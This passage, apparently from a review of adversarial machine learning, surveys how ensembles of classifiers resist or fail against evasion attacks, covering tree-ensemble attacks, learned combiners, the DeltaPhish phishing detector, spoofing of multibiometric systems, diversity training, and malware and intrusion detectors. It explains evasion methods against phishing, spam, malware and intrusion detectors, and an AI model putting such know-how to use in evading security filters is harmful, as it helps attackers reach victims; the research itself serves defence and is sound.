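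These findings are compatible with the gains that Biggio and colleagues found against attackers with full knowledge. An attacker with all the training data has nearly full knowledge, and the spam ensembles were again harder for such an attacker to evade than single SVMs. The 2010 simulations of limited knowledge could not have revealed the problem with surrogates, because they scrambled the ranking in the same way for single classifiers and ensembles.

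### Why many trees do not give the same benefit

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than some threshold, and ends at a leaf that holds a score. A random forest averages many trees trained with resampled data and random feature subsets. A boosted ensemble adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Both kinds of ensemble can use many features and still be easy to evade. A linear score falls in proportion to the change in a feature, but a tree's score can jump when a feature crosses a threshold. If many trees have thresholds just above a pixel's current value, a tiny change to that pixel can alter all of their scores.

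Gradient attacks do not work directly on trees, because the score is flat between jumps. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) expressed the search for the smallest successful change as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle. One set of variables records the answer to each question in the trees, and another records which leaf each tree reaches. The answers must be consistent, so a value below 3 must also be below 5. Each tree must reach the leaf its answers lead to, and the leaf scores must add up to the wrong decision. The solver finds the closest input to the original that meets these conditions, and the distance between the two is the exact attack radius.

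Kantchelian and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can solve this problem quickly for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether m short statements can all be true at once. Each statement becomes a tree that scores 1 if true and −m if false. The total is m if all are true and at most −1 otherwise, so finding an input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

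In practice, the solver worked on ordinary models. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked each on the same 100 images. They measured the size of a change by the number of altered pixels, the total change, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the largest change to any pixel. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified only 0.25 and 0.20 percent of ordinary test images, but they were the easiest to evade by all four measures.

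The search was not exact for the neural network and the nonlinear SVM, so their true radii may be smaller than reported. It was exact for the linear classifiers, which were also harder to evade than the tree ensembles, despite an error rate of 1.5 percent. The experiment did not test single trees, so it does not show whether an ensemble of trees is easier to evade than the single trees in it.

To make the boosted trees more robust, Kantchelian and colleagues developed adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, a fast approximate attack alters up to 28 pixels in every training image, and the next tree learns from both the original and altered images. After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its error rate on unaltered images was 0.20 percent, and attackers had to alter more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model in the study.

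By the other three measures, the hardened trees were easier to evade than the original ones, as successful attacks proved. The gain is less certain, because a smaller attack may exist than the one reported. The exact search on the hardened trees was still running after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack found within an hour.

### Later work on robust trees

Later training methods come with guarantees, such as the one in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must lie far enough apart that a permitted change to one feature cannot affect several trees at once. An algorithm can then check robustness in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. In the experiments, these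 ensembles were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones but usually more robust. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method to boosted trees, with a polynomial-time check for attacks that can change each feature only by a limited amount.

Methods of training on attacks have also improved. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) trains classifiers on additional examples from Square Attack, a random search that needs only the classifier's scores. On phishing data, this raised a robustness index for boosted trees from 0.372 to 0.755, close to a random forest's 0.769. The index measures resistance to Square Attack, the same attack used in training, so other attacks could be more effective.

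Tree ensembles can be harder to evade than other models. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested network intrusion detectors at a false positive rate of about 1 percent and let the attacker alter 42 of their 82 features. When the attacker could roughly double a typical feature, the random forest and the boosted trees kept detection rates of 99.7 percent against a search designed for trees. An exact search based on Kantchelian and colleagues' method confirmed their robustness. A convolutional neural network's detection rate fell to 90.9 percent under the strongest attack on it.

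The training and test data in Zaro's main experiment could both contain nearly identical traffic from the same session. When later traffic was held back for testing, the tree ensembles still caught more than 98 percent of the altered attacks, although this test did not include the search designed for trees. They did much worse on kinds of attack that were missing from the training data. In the main experiment, the random forest caught 76.2 percent of these on average and the boosted trees caught 40.2 percent.

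## Combination rules learned from data

If a learned combiner is trained without examples manipulated to evade detection, it gives most weight to the member that best separates ordinary malicious inputs from legitimate ones. That member may also be the easiest to manipulate, and the training data would not show this.

Suppose a phishing detector combines two classifiers, A and B, whose errors are independent. Each gives legitimate pages scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for phishing pages follow bell curves with the same spread, but average 6 on A and 2 on B. The most accurate combiner adds six times A's score to twice B's. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it catches more than 99.9 percent of phishing pages.

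An attacker now rewrites the pages so that A scores them like legitimate ones, but does not try to evade B. The combiner catches only about 5 percent of the rewritten pages, although B by itself would catch 37 percent at the same false positive rate. The random variation in A's score, multiplied by six, obscures B's evidence. The any-flag rule catches 29 percent of the rewritten pages and more than 99.9 percent of the unaltered ones. A designer who tests only on unaltered pages would see almost no difference between the two rules.

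### DeltaPhish

Corona and colleagues designed DeltaPhish to find phishing pages that criminals hide on hacked websites. Such a page imitates a bank, for example, so it usually differs from the rest of the site. DeltaPhish compares each page with the site's homepage.

Both members are linear SVMs that compare the page with the homepage. The first compares their HTML code using 11 features, most of which measure how far two sets overlap. For example, if the page and the homepage each link to three addresses and share one, they link to five different addresses in total, so the feature is 1/5. The second compares screenshots. It records the colours and the directions of edges in 21 parts of each image as 12,348 values, and for each value it keeps the smaller of the page's and the homepage's.

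Corona and colleagues collected 1,012 phishing pages and 4,499 legitimate pages from the same websites. They trained on 60 percent of the sites, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Without an attack, the HTML member detected more than 97 percent of phishing pages at a false positive rate below 0.5 percent. The screenshot member detected more than 80 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

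They combined the two scores in three ways:

- The maximum rule uses the higher score.
- The trained combiner is an SVM that can draw a curved boundary between phishing and legitimate pairs of scores. It learns from scores on pages that the members did not train on, since members tend to look too accurate on their own training pages.
- The adversarially trained combiner is the same kind of SVM with simulated attacks added to its training data, in a proportion of 30 percent. Each simulated attack keeps a phishing page's screenshot score and replaces its HTML score with a random number between 0 and 1.

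The attacker in the test knew the HTML member's weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. A single change, most likely to the link feature, was enough to evade the HTML member. The trained combiner did slightly better, but its detection rate also dropped sharply after the first few changes. The maximum rule and the adversarially trained combiner kept their detection rates above 70 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The adversarially trained combiner did better than the maximum rule after one change and about as well after several, but it was slightly less accurate when there was no attack.

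The attack did not affect the screenshot member, which would have kept its detection rate of more than 80 percent if used alone. Even the two better rules seem to detect less of this attack than the screenshot member alone, perhaps by around 10 percentage points, but they catch nearly all ordinary phishing pages, which the screenshot member cannot do.

### The member that was not attacked

The figure of 70 percent assumes that attackers don't try to fool the screenshot member. Corona and colleagues argue that a phishing page has to look like the site it imitates, so changing its appearance would alert victims. They concede that a more advanced attacker might try, but note that under the maximum rule the attacker would still have to fool both members.

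As with other any-flag rules, that requirement helps only if at least one member is hard to fool, and the experiment did not measure whether the screenshot member is. People and classifiers also notice different things. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which small pixel changes made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, though the picture looked the same to people. DeltaPhish's coarse counts of colours and edges may be less sensitive to such changes, but an attacker might copy the homepage's colours and banners into parts of the page that victims rarely look at.

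The test was too pessimistic in another respect, because it let the attacker set any HTML feature to 0 or 1. To raise the link feature to 1, a phishing page must contain exactly the same links as the homepage, which could ruin the scam. Real attackers may therefore have more trouble with the HTML member than the simulated attacker did, and less trouble with the screenshot member.

The adversarially trained combiner also needs to be tested separately. If the screenshot score stays fixed, the best attack on the maximum rule is to lower the HTML score as far as possible. Against an SVM with a curved boundary, however, a moderately low HTML score could work better than a very low one. The combiner also had no examples of manipulated screenshot scores to learn from, because all the simulated attacks targeted the HTML member.

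### Faking one trait of several

A multibiometric system identifies people by several traits, such as face and fingerprint. A matcher for each trait compares the person's sample with a stored record and gives a similarity score. The system accepts the person if the combined score is high enough. Impostors are the malicious inputs, so a false positive is the rejection of a genuine user. Designers often assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait.

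*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) examines systems in which an impostor has successfully faked one trait, and proposes two combination rules that take into account how hard each trait is to fake. *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009) tests similar rules, simulating a perfect fake by pairing an impostor's own fingerprint with a genuine sample of the victim's face.

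They compared these rules with the likelihood ratio, which divides how common a pair of scores is among genuine users by how common it is among impostors. No rule makes fewer errors than the likelihood ratio if both distributions are known exactly, but designers usually estimate the impostor distribution from impostors who have not faked anything. At a threshold that let in 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors, the likelihood ratio let in 42.99 percent of impostors with a faked face.

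The extended likelihood ratio includes fakes among the impostors. Ling and colleagues assumed that 1 percent of impostors try to fake the face, the fingerprint or both, with each of the three equally likely. They judged that 70 percent of attempts to fake a face succeed, and 30 percent of attempts to fake a fingerprint. Under these assumptions, about 0.4 percent of impostors successfully fake only the face.

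Even this small share limits how much a matching face can raise the ratio. Suppose a face score is a million times more common among genuine users than among ordinary impostors, while the fingerprint score is a thousand times less common. The ordinary ratio is 1,000, which strongly favours acceptance. In the extended version, 0.4 percent of impostors have face scores just like a genuine user's, so the face can multiply the ratio by at most 1/0.004, or 250. The combined ratio is then about 0.25, which favours rejection. The effect is similar to clipping a score before averaging.

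The extended rule accepted 4.33 percent of impostors with a faked face, and the other new rule, which uses fuzzy logic, accepted 4.71 percent. However, Ling and colleagues set the thresholds by the share of ordinary impostors accepted, and the likelihood ratio and a weighted sum performed best when nobody attacked. The new rules therefore probably rejected more genuine users, which may explain part of their advantage.

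Even an imperfect fake can get an impostor accepted. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues simulated such fakes using scores from 517 people. One system that normally accepted 1 percent of impostors accepted more than half when a fake fingerprint moved the fingerprint scores 15 percent of the way from an impostor's to a genuine user's. Faking the face did less damage because the fingerprint matcher was more accurate and could still catch many impostors. Akhtar and colleagues warn, though, that the same percentage may not represent equally good fakes of a face and a fingerprint.

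*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that spoof attacks made combined systems considerably more vulnerable, but that these systems were still generally more robust than single matchers, with some exceptions. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* adds that each extra trait gives an intruder another point to attack.

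### Tests with real fakes

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, dispute the assumption that fakes score like genuine traits. They studied fake fingerprints made from materials such as gelatin, latex and silicone, and fake faces presented as photographs and masks. On a scale where 0 represents the scores of an impostor's own trait and 1 those of the genuine trait, groups of fake fingerprints averaged between 0.08 and 0.40, while fake faces ranged from 0.38 to 0.91. The assumption was therefore far too pessimistic for fingerprints but nearly right for the most effective photographs.

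They then tested ten combination rules with a different set of real fakes. They set every rule to reject 2 percent of genuine users, so the false positive rates match. The table shows how many impostors seven of the rules accepted:

| Rule | With a fake fingerprint | With a fake face |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of the scores | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum score | 53.5% | 9.3% |
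| Likelihood ratio | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| SVM | 42.0% | 5.5% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| SVM trained on simulated attacks | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The standard deviations across 25 runs were between about 5 and 30 points, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern fits the two-member example. The fingerprint matcher was more accurate, and the ordinary learned rules did worse than a plain sum when an impostor faked the fingerprint. They did well against fake faces, since they give the face matcher less weight.

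The SVM trained on simulated attacks gave the best result against fake fingerprints but the worst against fake faces. If half of all impostors fake nothing, a quarter use a fake face and a quarter use a fake fingerprint, this SVM accepts 9.3 percent of impostors, while the product rule accepts 7.1 percent. Biggio and colleagues expect trained rules to do well in a wider variety of cases, because a fixed rule such as the product suits only some score distributions.

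The extended likelihood ratio did worse than the ordinary one against fake fingerprints, although it was designed to resist fakes. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the rule's assumption that fakes are perfect. They also set the assumed share of impostors who fake a trait at 50 percent, whereas Ling and colleagues used 1 percent in their experiment.

The minimum rule accepts a person only if both similarity scores are high enough, so it is a form of the any-flag rule, like the maximum rule in DeltaPhish. Here it did worst against fake fingerprints. To reject only 2 percent of genuine users, it needed a threshold so low that it accepted 3.8 percent of impostors who had faked nothing, while no other rule accepted more than 0.4 percent. It applied the same threshold to both matchers, and separate thresholds might have worked better.

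Biggio and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the region of scores that each rule accepts. An ordinary combiner only has to separate genuine users from ordinary impostors, so its accepting region can include pairs of scores that neither group produces, such as a high fingerprint score with a low face score. An impostor with one good fake produces such a pair. More secure rules enclose the genuine users' scores more tightly, and a one-class combiner does this by learning only from legitimate inputs.

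### Using the median

With more samples, a system can use a rule whose result a few fakes cannot decide. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, combined four fingerprints and a face for each of 85 artificial users. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected.

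Adding the scores gave an equal error rate of 0 percent with no fakes, 2.32 percent with one fake and 5.71 percent with two. Taking the median gave 0.42, 0.87 and 1.20 percent in the same cases, but the rate rose to 3.91 percent with three fakes. The median of five scores reaches a threshold only if at least three of the scores do, so it works as a majority vote, and two fakes are not a majority.

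These figures may understate the damage, because the equal error rate uses a different threshold for each number of faked samples. The designer of a real system has to choose a threshold without knowing how many samples an impostor will fake.

Wild and colleagues also added liveness scores, which estimate whether each sample comes from a living person. Their method averages the samples closest to the median, then applies a boundary learned from examples that include fakes. Its equal error rate was 0.47 percent with no fakes and only 1.81 percent with all five samples faked. The liveness scores must account for most of the gain in the second case, because the median can't help when every sample is fake. When they instead rejected a person if any sample looked fake, the equal error rate was about 22 percent, because the false alarms on the five samples added up.

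### When the weights depend on the input

Some combiners calculate new weights for every input. In the harmful-content detector of Chai and colleagues, a language model generates several paraphrases of each post, and several members score the original and every paraphrase. A neural network, the weight assigner, then sets the weight of each score. A score gets a higher starting weight if it comes from a member whose scores vary little between paraphrases, or if it is for a version of the post on which the members agree.

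Chai and colleagues argue that the members must be trained to resist attacks and the weight assigner must learn how reliable each member is under attack. If the weight assigner learns from the same altered posts as the members, it may give too much weight to a member that has merely memorised them. They therefore train the members and the weight assigner in turn, on separate datasets that both include simulated attacks.

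They report higher accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content. This result is for the whole detector, including the paraphrases, so it is only indirect evidence for their argument about the weights. Weights that depend on the input may give attackers another target. For example, if every paraphrase of an altered post fools the same member, that member's scores will be consistent, and the detector may give them a high weight.

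### Conditions for a secure combiner, and its cost

A learned combiner cannot make up for the lack of a robust member. In the two-member example, A gives the rewritten pages the same scores as legitimate ones, so only B's score can help detect them. No combination rule can therefore catch more than 37 percent of them at a false positive rate of 1 percent. To catch 80 percent, the detector would have to flag about 12 percent of legitimate pages.

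If an ensemble has a robust member, the combiner has to learn when to rely on it. The combiner's training data should include attacks of realistic strength on every member that an attacker can reach, and the scores should come from inputs that the members did not train on. It also helps to limit how far one score that indicates a legitimate input can outweigh the others, as the extended likelihood ratio does. The designer then has to attack the finished combiner, because a decision boundary that stops the simulated attacks may not stop others.

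This protection increases false positives because some legitimate inputs resemble successful attacks. A legitimate page with familiar code and an unusual design can get the same two scores from DeltaPhish as a phishing page with rewritten code. The combiner receives only the scores, so it must flag both pages or neither. Corona and colleagues found that adding simulated attacks to the training data raised the false positive rate. They suggest adjusting the share of simulated attacks, or making them less extreme by drawing their HTML scores from values closer to those of ordinary phishing pages. The best share depends on how often attackers will manipulate the HTML code, which a designer can only guess before the detector is in use.

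## Diversity, and attacks that fool several members at once

Designers usually want an ensemble's members to be diverse, so that when one makes a mistake the others can correct it. But to resist an attacker, the members need different weaknesses, and members that make different mistakes on ordinary inputs can still share a weakness.

Suppose every spam email in a collection contains the word "lottery". One filter flags emails that contain both "lottery" and "winner", a second flags those with "lottery" and "claim", and a third flags those with "lottery" and "urgent". Each filter's second word is missing from a different tenth of the spam. Each filter therefore misses 10 percent of the spam, but a majority vote catches all of it because no two filters miss the same email. A spammer can still evade all three filters by misspelling only "lottery".

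Ensemble members can also make the same mistakes without being vulnerable to the same attack. If one filter reads the text and another checks the sender's address, both may miss the same new spam campaign. On all other spam, rewriting the text evades only the filter that reads it.

Researchers have long measured diversity by how members differ on ordinary inputs. Jonas and Evans point out that studies of these measures assumed inputs are drawn independently from the same source, which is not true when an attacker chooses them.

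### Transfer and joint attacks

Gradients help predict whether an attack on one member will transfer to another. The cosine similarity of two members' gradients, g₁ and g₂, is g₁·g₂ / (|g₁||g₂|). It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a small change aimed at the first member lowers the second member's score 60 percent as much as the first's.

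If the gradients are perpendicular, a small attack on one member has almost no effect on the other, so a system may be able to reject the input because the members disagree. But an attacker who knows both members can change the input in a direction between the two gradients. As with two perpendicular linear tests, a change √2 times as long can fool both members if they are equally hard to fool. With n such members the factor is √n, so it takes four members to double the attack radius. This gain disappears if the limit on the attack applies to each pixel separately and the members use different pixels.

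When an ensemble averages its members' scores, an attacker can follow the gradient of the average. If the n members' gradients are equally long and every pair has cosine similarity c, the average's gradient is √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n) times as long as a single member's. For three members, this factor is 1 if c is 1, 0.58 if c is 0, and 0 if c is −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs can share. At a factor of 0, the average score is flat at that input, but it may slope again a short distance away.

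Attackers of neural networks usually try to raise the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared several ways to attack four image classifiers at once. Raising the members' average loss worked best, and raising the loss of a random member at each step worked slightly less well. Raising only the highest of the four losses was much less effective, probably because the attack then concentrates on the member it has already fooled most.

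Attacking several models at once also helps attackers who cannot inspect the target. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, note that input changes that fool several models tend to transfer better to others, so an attacker can train several surrogate models and attack them together.

### Training members to have different weaknesses

Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in 2019. It trains the members together and, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes, adds an entropy term and the logarithm of a diversity term. For members with losses L₁ to Lₙ, the training minimises

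L₁ + … + Lₙ − αH − β log D

where α and β set the strength of the two terms. H is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. D measures how differently the members divide their probability among the wrong classes. Given a picture of a cat, one member might consider a dog the next most likely answer, and another a frog. For two members, D is 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity between their lists of wrong-class probabilities. The members can therefore differ while all still choose the right class.

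D describes the members' answers but not how they change under attack. Two members can have different second choices and still both lose confidence in "cat" when the attacker changes the same pixels. The measure is also useless for an ordinary spam or malware detector, which has only one wrong class for each input.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) directly penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. For two members, a simple version of this loss is L₁ + L₂ + λ cos(g₁, g₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the members' losses, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of those losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

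Such a penalty compares gradients at particular training images, and the gradients may line up again after a small change to an image. TRS (2021), short for "transferability reduced smooth", therefore penalises the length of the gradients as well as their similarity, as Deng and Mu (2023) explain in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. When gradients are short, a small change to the image has little effect on the loss, so penalising their length can make each member more robust by itself.

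Deng and Mu also warn that encouraging diversity can leave some members vulnerable to certain attacks, which weakens the ensemble if the other members cannot correct their errors. DVERGE (2020) addresses this by training each member to resist attacks that exploit the other members' weaknesses. DVERGE alters an image slightly until one member's internal features resemble those of a different image. The other members then learn to give the altered image its original label.

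None of these terms measures the loss after an attack on the ensemble's combined output. *Beware the Black-Box* proposes testing ADP with attacks crafted on a surrogate, which should fail against the ensemble if the training has reduced transfer. Even if they fail, a joint attack could still succeed.

### Stronger attacks on diverse ensembles

Pang and colleagues tested ADP against several standard gradient attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined ADP in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and concluded that it was not robust. They then chose another ensemble defence to see whether it would do better.

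That defence gives each class a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and trains one member to predict each digit. Each member therefore learns to separate a different random group of classes from the rest. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. If two codewords differ in seven places and the members output clear 0s and 1s, an attacker has to flip at least four of those seven digits to change the ensemble's choice from one class to the other.

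The defence's developers reported nearly 40 percent accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same flat grey, and if there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10 percent right. The developers took their result as evidence of robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues recognised it as a sign that the defence was hiding its gradients from the attack.

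Tramèr and colleagues also studied a classifier that combines three networks and adds up four scores for each class. Standard attacks had failed even with unreasonably large changes to the input, but only one of the four scores varied much between classes. The other three made the classifier harder to test and added little protection. The researchers attacked only the score that varied, kept within the usual limits on those changes, and cut accuracy below 5 percent on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

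Grefenstette and colleagues' results show how much a weak attack can exaggerate an ensemble's robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without any defence and attacked them with a repeated gradient search that could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The ensemble's two members differed only in their random starting weights.

| Steps in the search | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of two networks averaged |
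|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 52% |
| 20 | 9% | 38% |
| 500 | 4% | 2% |

After five steps the ensemble seems far more robust than the single network. After 500 steps it is slightly worse.

Combining different defences has not solved the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested two designs whose parts were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses, along with a set of separate attack detectors. Attacks designed for these systems defeated them with small changes to the inputs, and the combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than their parts. Some of the attacks also transferred between defences.

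Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, tried many more weak defences, with 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each member rotates, shifts, cleans or otherwise transforms the image before classifying it. Against attackers unaware of the defence, the digit ensembles improved on an undefended network by 8 to 96 percent, depending on the attack.

Against an attacker with full knowledge, the error rate of a majority vote was only 10 to 20 percent lower than the undefended network's, and no lower for the smallest changes to the images. That attack used a single gradient step, so a longer search could reduce the ensemble's advantage further. But Meng and colleagues point out that attacking the ensemble took about five times as long per image and that the altered images were easier to detect.

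### Training the ensemble as a single model

Adversarial training can prepare each member separately for attacks on that member, or all the members together for attacks on the whole ensemble. Grefenstette and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy after a 500-step attack:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One network, adversarially trained | 44% |
| One larger network, adversarially trained | 47% |
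| Two networks, trained separately and then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks, trained together | 52% |

The larger network has about as many parameters as the two smaller ones combined, so it serves as a single-model baseline of similar size. The jointly trained pair beat it by 5 points, while the separately trained pair did not beat it. The jointly trained pair was also slightly more accurate without an attack, at 87 percent against 85 percent, but an undefended network reached 95 percent.

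The benefit did not keep growing with the number of members. Under a 20-step attack, jointly trained ensembles of two and four networks both reached 52 percent.

In a separate test with stronger attacks, the ensemble of four was accurate on 49.7 percent of images, while its members alone were accurate on between 23.7 and 43.9 percent. The larger single network is a fairer comparison than the individual members, because joint training does not prepare them to work alone, and one of them classified only 49 percent of unaltered images correctly.

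Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be more confident about the images on which it is robust, and so have more influence on the average when it is right, but they did not test this. They took more care than most to rule out hidden gradients, repeating the attack with an average of the networks' raw scores instead of their probabilities. Accuracy under attack fell by only one point, to 48.7 percent.

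### A proof that two networks can beat one

Deng and Mu tried to explain mathematically why ensembles trained against attacks do better than single networks. Such training tends to make the loss change more smoothly, which makes it harder for a network to separate what they call an ambiguous pair, two similar inputs from different classes. According to their theorem, an ensemble of two networks that averages their scores, or takes the higher score for each class, has a lower expected error on these pairs than a single network.

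The theorem requires that, with a probability of at least 42.5 percent, a network classifies one input of the pair correctly with a high score and mistakenly puts the other in the same class with a lower score. The loss must also be smooth enough, and the two inputs close enough together.

For example, suppose a phishing email closely resembles a legitimate newsletter. The first network gives the phishing email a phishing probability of 0.8 and the newsletter 0.55, so it misclassifies the newsletter. The second network gives them 0.45 and 0.2, so it misclassifies the phishing email. The averages are 0.625 for the phishing email and 0.375 for the newsletter, so the ensemble classifies both correctly.

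This advantage does not necessarily hold under attack, because the theorem applies to errors on a fixed set of inputs, and an attacker can change the inputs in response to the ensemble. In the example, the ensemble lets the phishing email through once an attacker lowers the first network's phishing probability from 0.8 to just below 0.55. The first network alone would still flag the email until that probability fell below 0.5. On this email, the ensemble is easier to fool than its better member, even though it makes fewer mistakes when there is no attack.

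The theorem also compares the ensemble with an average single network of the same type, not with the strongest member, so the ensemble could still be less secure than that member. It covers only two-member ensembles and assumes the networks are examples of one general type, but Grefenstette and colleagues found that joint training can produce members with very different abilities.

Deng and Mu used the theorem to design another training method. It assigns particular members to handle attacks that are difficult for the whole ensemble, and adds a penalty for the worst member's failures. They report that it improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17 percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These experiments are more direct evidence about attacks than the theorem is.

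### Malware and intrusion detectors

Li and Li tested Android malware detectors against 26 attacks, using two collections of apps. Combining neural networks improved robustness when the individual networks were already robust enough, but had unpredictable effects when those networks were vulnerable.

A limit on majority votes may explain this. As in the earlier example with five inputs, a majority vote among three members can fail at most one and a half times as often as its average member. If each member withstands attacks on 90 percent of inputs, the vote withstands at least 85 percent. If each withstands only 40 percent, the vote could withstand anything from 10 percent, when the same change fools two members on each of the other inputs, to 100 percent, when no change fools two members at once. Li and Li's ensembles used weighted averages of scores instead of votes, so these limits do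 not apply to them exactly, but weak members leave more room for shared weaknesses in either case.

When nobody attacked, the adversarially trained ensembles were less accurate on both malicious and harmless apps. Li and Li found that these ensembles relied more on weaker clues, such as a component that displays advertisements. Evening out the weights of a linear filter involves a similar trade-off. None of the detectors withstood attacks that imitated harmless apps or attacks that repeatedly chose the best of several methods.

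*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared nine single detectors with three ensembles on network traffic: one of neural networks, one of tree models, and one of both. The results varied greatly by attack. An attack that changes a few influential features evaded single neural networks at least 95 percent of the time, but the neural ensemble only 59 percent of the time. Another attack, which estimates gradients from the detector's scores, evaded the single networks 2 to 3 percent of the time and the ensemble 39 percent of the time.

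An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the highest success rate against each detector matters most. By this measure the detectors barely differ. The best attack against each detector succeeded 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the time for single detectors and 96.6 to 99.7 percent for ensembles. One of Zhang, Liu and Dong's attacks evaded logistic regression 98.4 percent of the time, although they call it the most robust model.

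They also developed an adaptive attack that mixes several methods in proportions adjusted to suit the target. It evaded the ensembles more than half the time. The mixtures they used against the ensembles included two methods that were not the strongest available, so this figure understates what an attacker could achieve.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested network intrusion detectors with eight attacks crafted against a single neural network. Three ensembles combined the same nine detectors, one by majority vote, one by averaging probabilities and one with a learned combiner. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of malicious and normal traffic classified correctly, averaged 0.87 on a mixture of ordinary and altered traffic. Two of the nine detectors did better alone, LightGBM (a boosted tree model)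 with 0.91 and a small neural network with 0.89.

The attacks evaded the learned combiner 52 percent of the time, the averaging combiner 55 percent and the majority vote 60 percent. The reported detection rates imply that the attacks evaded LightGBM only about 25 percent of the time. Alatawi's paper gives the average success rate against the single detectors as 41 percent in the abstract and 56 percent in the main text, and the detection rates fit the 56 percent figure.

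The choice of members may explain much of the ensembles' poor performance. Alatawi picked detectors that did well on ordinary traffic. Seven of the nine used decision trees, so a weakness common to tree models could decide a majority vote. The network used to create the attacks was also a member, so the attacker gained one vote with almost no extra effort.

The comparison probably understates the danger to all the detectors, including LightGBM, because the attacks directly targeted only that one network. However, the attacks changed numerical descriptions of the traffic rather than the traffic itself, and some of those changes may be impossible in real traffic.

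Adversarial training improved the results considerably. An ensemble of LightGBM models trained on the altered traffic let through only 3 percent of the attacks. A single LightGBM model trained the same way did almost as well, scoring 0.95 on Alatawi's combined index of accuracy and robustness to the ensemble's 0.98. Both learned from the same eight kinds of attack used in the test, all made for the same surrogate, so an attacker who targets the new ensemble could succeed much more often.

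## Choosing a member at random for each input

A randomised ensemble draws one member at random for each input, choosing member i with probability pᵢ, and gives that member's answer. The attacker may know every member and these probabilities, but has to choose the altered input before the draw. A change that fools only some members therefore works only when one of them is drawn. Classifying an input takes no more computing than using one member, although the designer has to train and store all of them.

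When an attacker changes an input, the attack's chance of success is the probability of choosing a member that the change fools. The ensemble's worst-case error is the attacker's best chance of success on each input, averaged over all inputs, and its robust accuracy is 1 minus that error.

### No weaker than the average member

An attacker who knew in advance which member would be chosen for each input could use the best attack on that member. The attack would succeed on average p₁e₁ + … + pₙeₙ of the time, where pᵢ is the probability of choosing member i and eᵢ is that member's worst-case error. An attacker who doesn't know the choice in advance can do no better, so the ensemble's worst-case error is at most this weighted average.

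A majority vote has no such guarantee. The three members in the earlier example each had a robust accuracy of 60 percent, but their vote could fall to 40 percent. Choosing among them at random with equal odds scores 60 percent in both of the arrangements described there. It does no better because, on each input, a single change fools every member that the attacker can fool, so knowing which member was drawn would not help the attacker. Random choice beats the members' mean robust accuracy only on inputs where fooling different members requires different changes.

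Two cases with two members and equal odds show the range:

- The attacker can fool either member on every input, but no single change fools both. Each member has a robust accuracy of 0 percent, and the random choice has 50 percent.
- One member has a robust accuracy of 50 percent and the other 0 percent. The random choice is guaranteed only 25 percent, and a designer who always used the better member would get 50.

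In the second case, choosing at random cannot outperform the better member alone. The attacker can fool the weak member on every input, and so succeeds at least half the time.

### Hiding the filter from spammers

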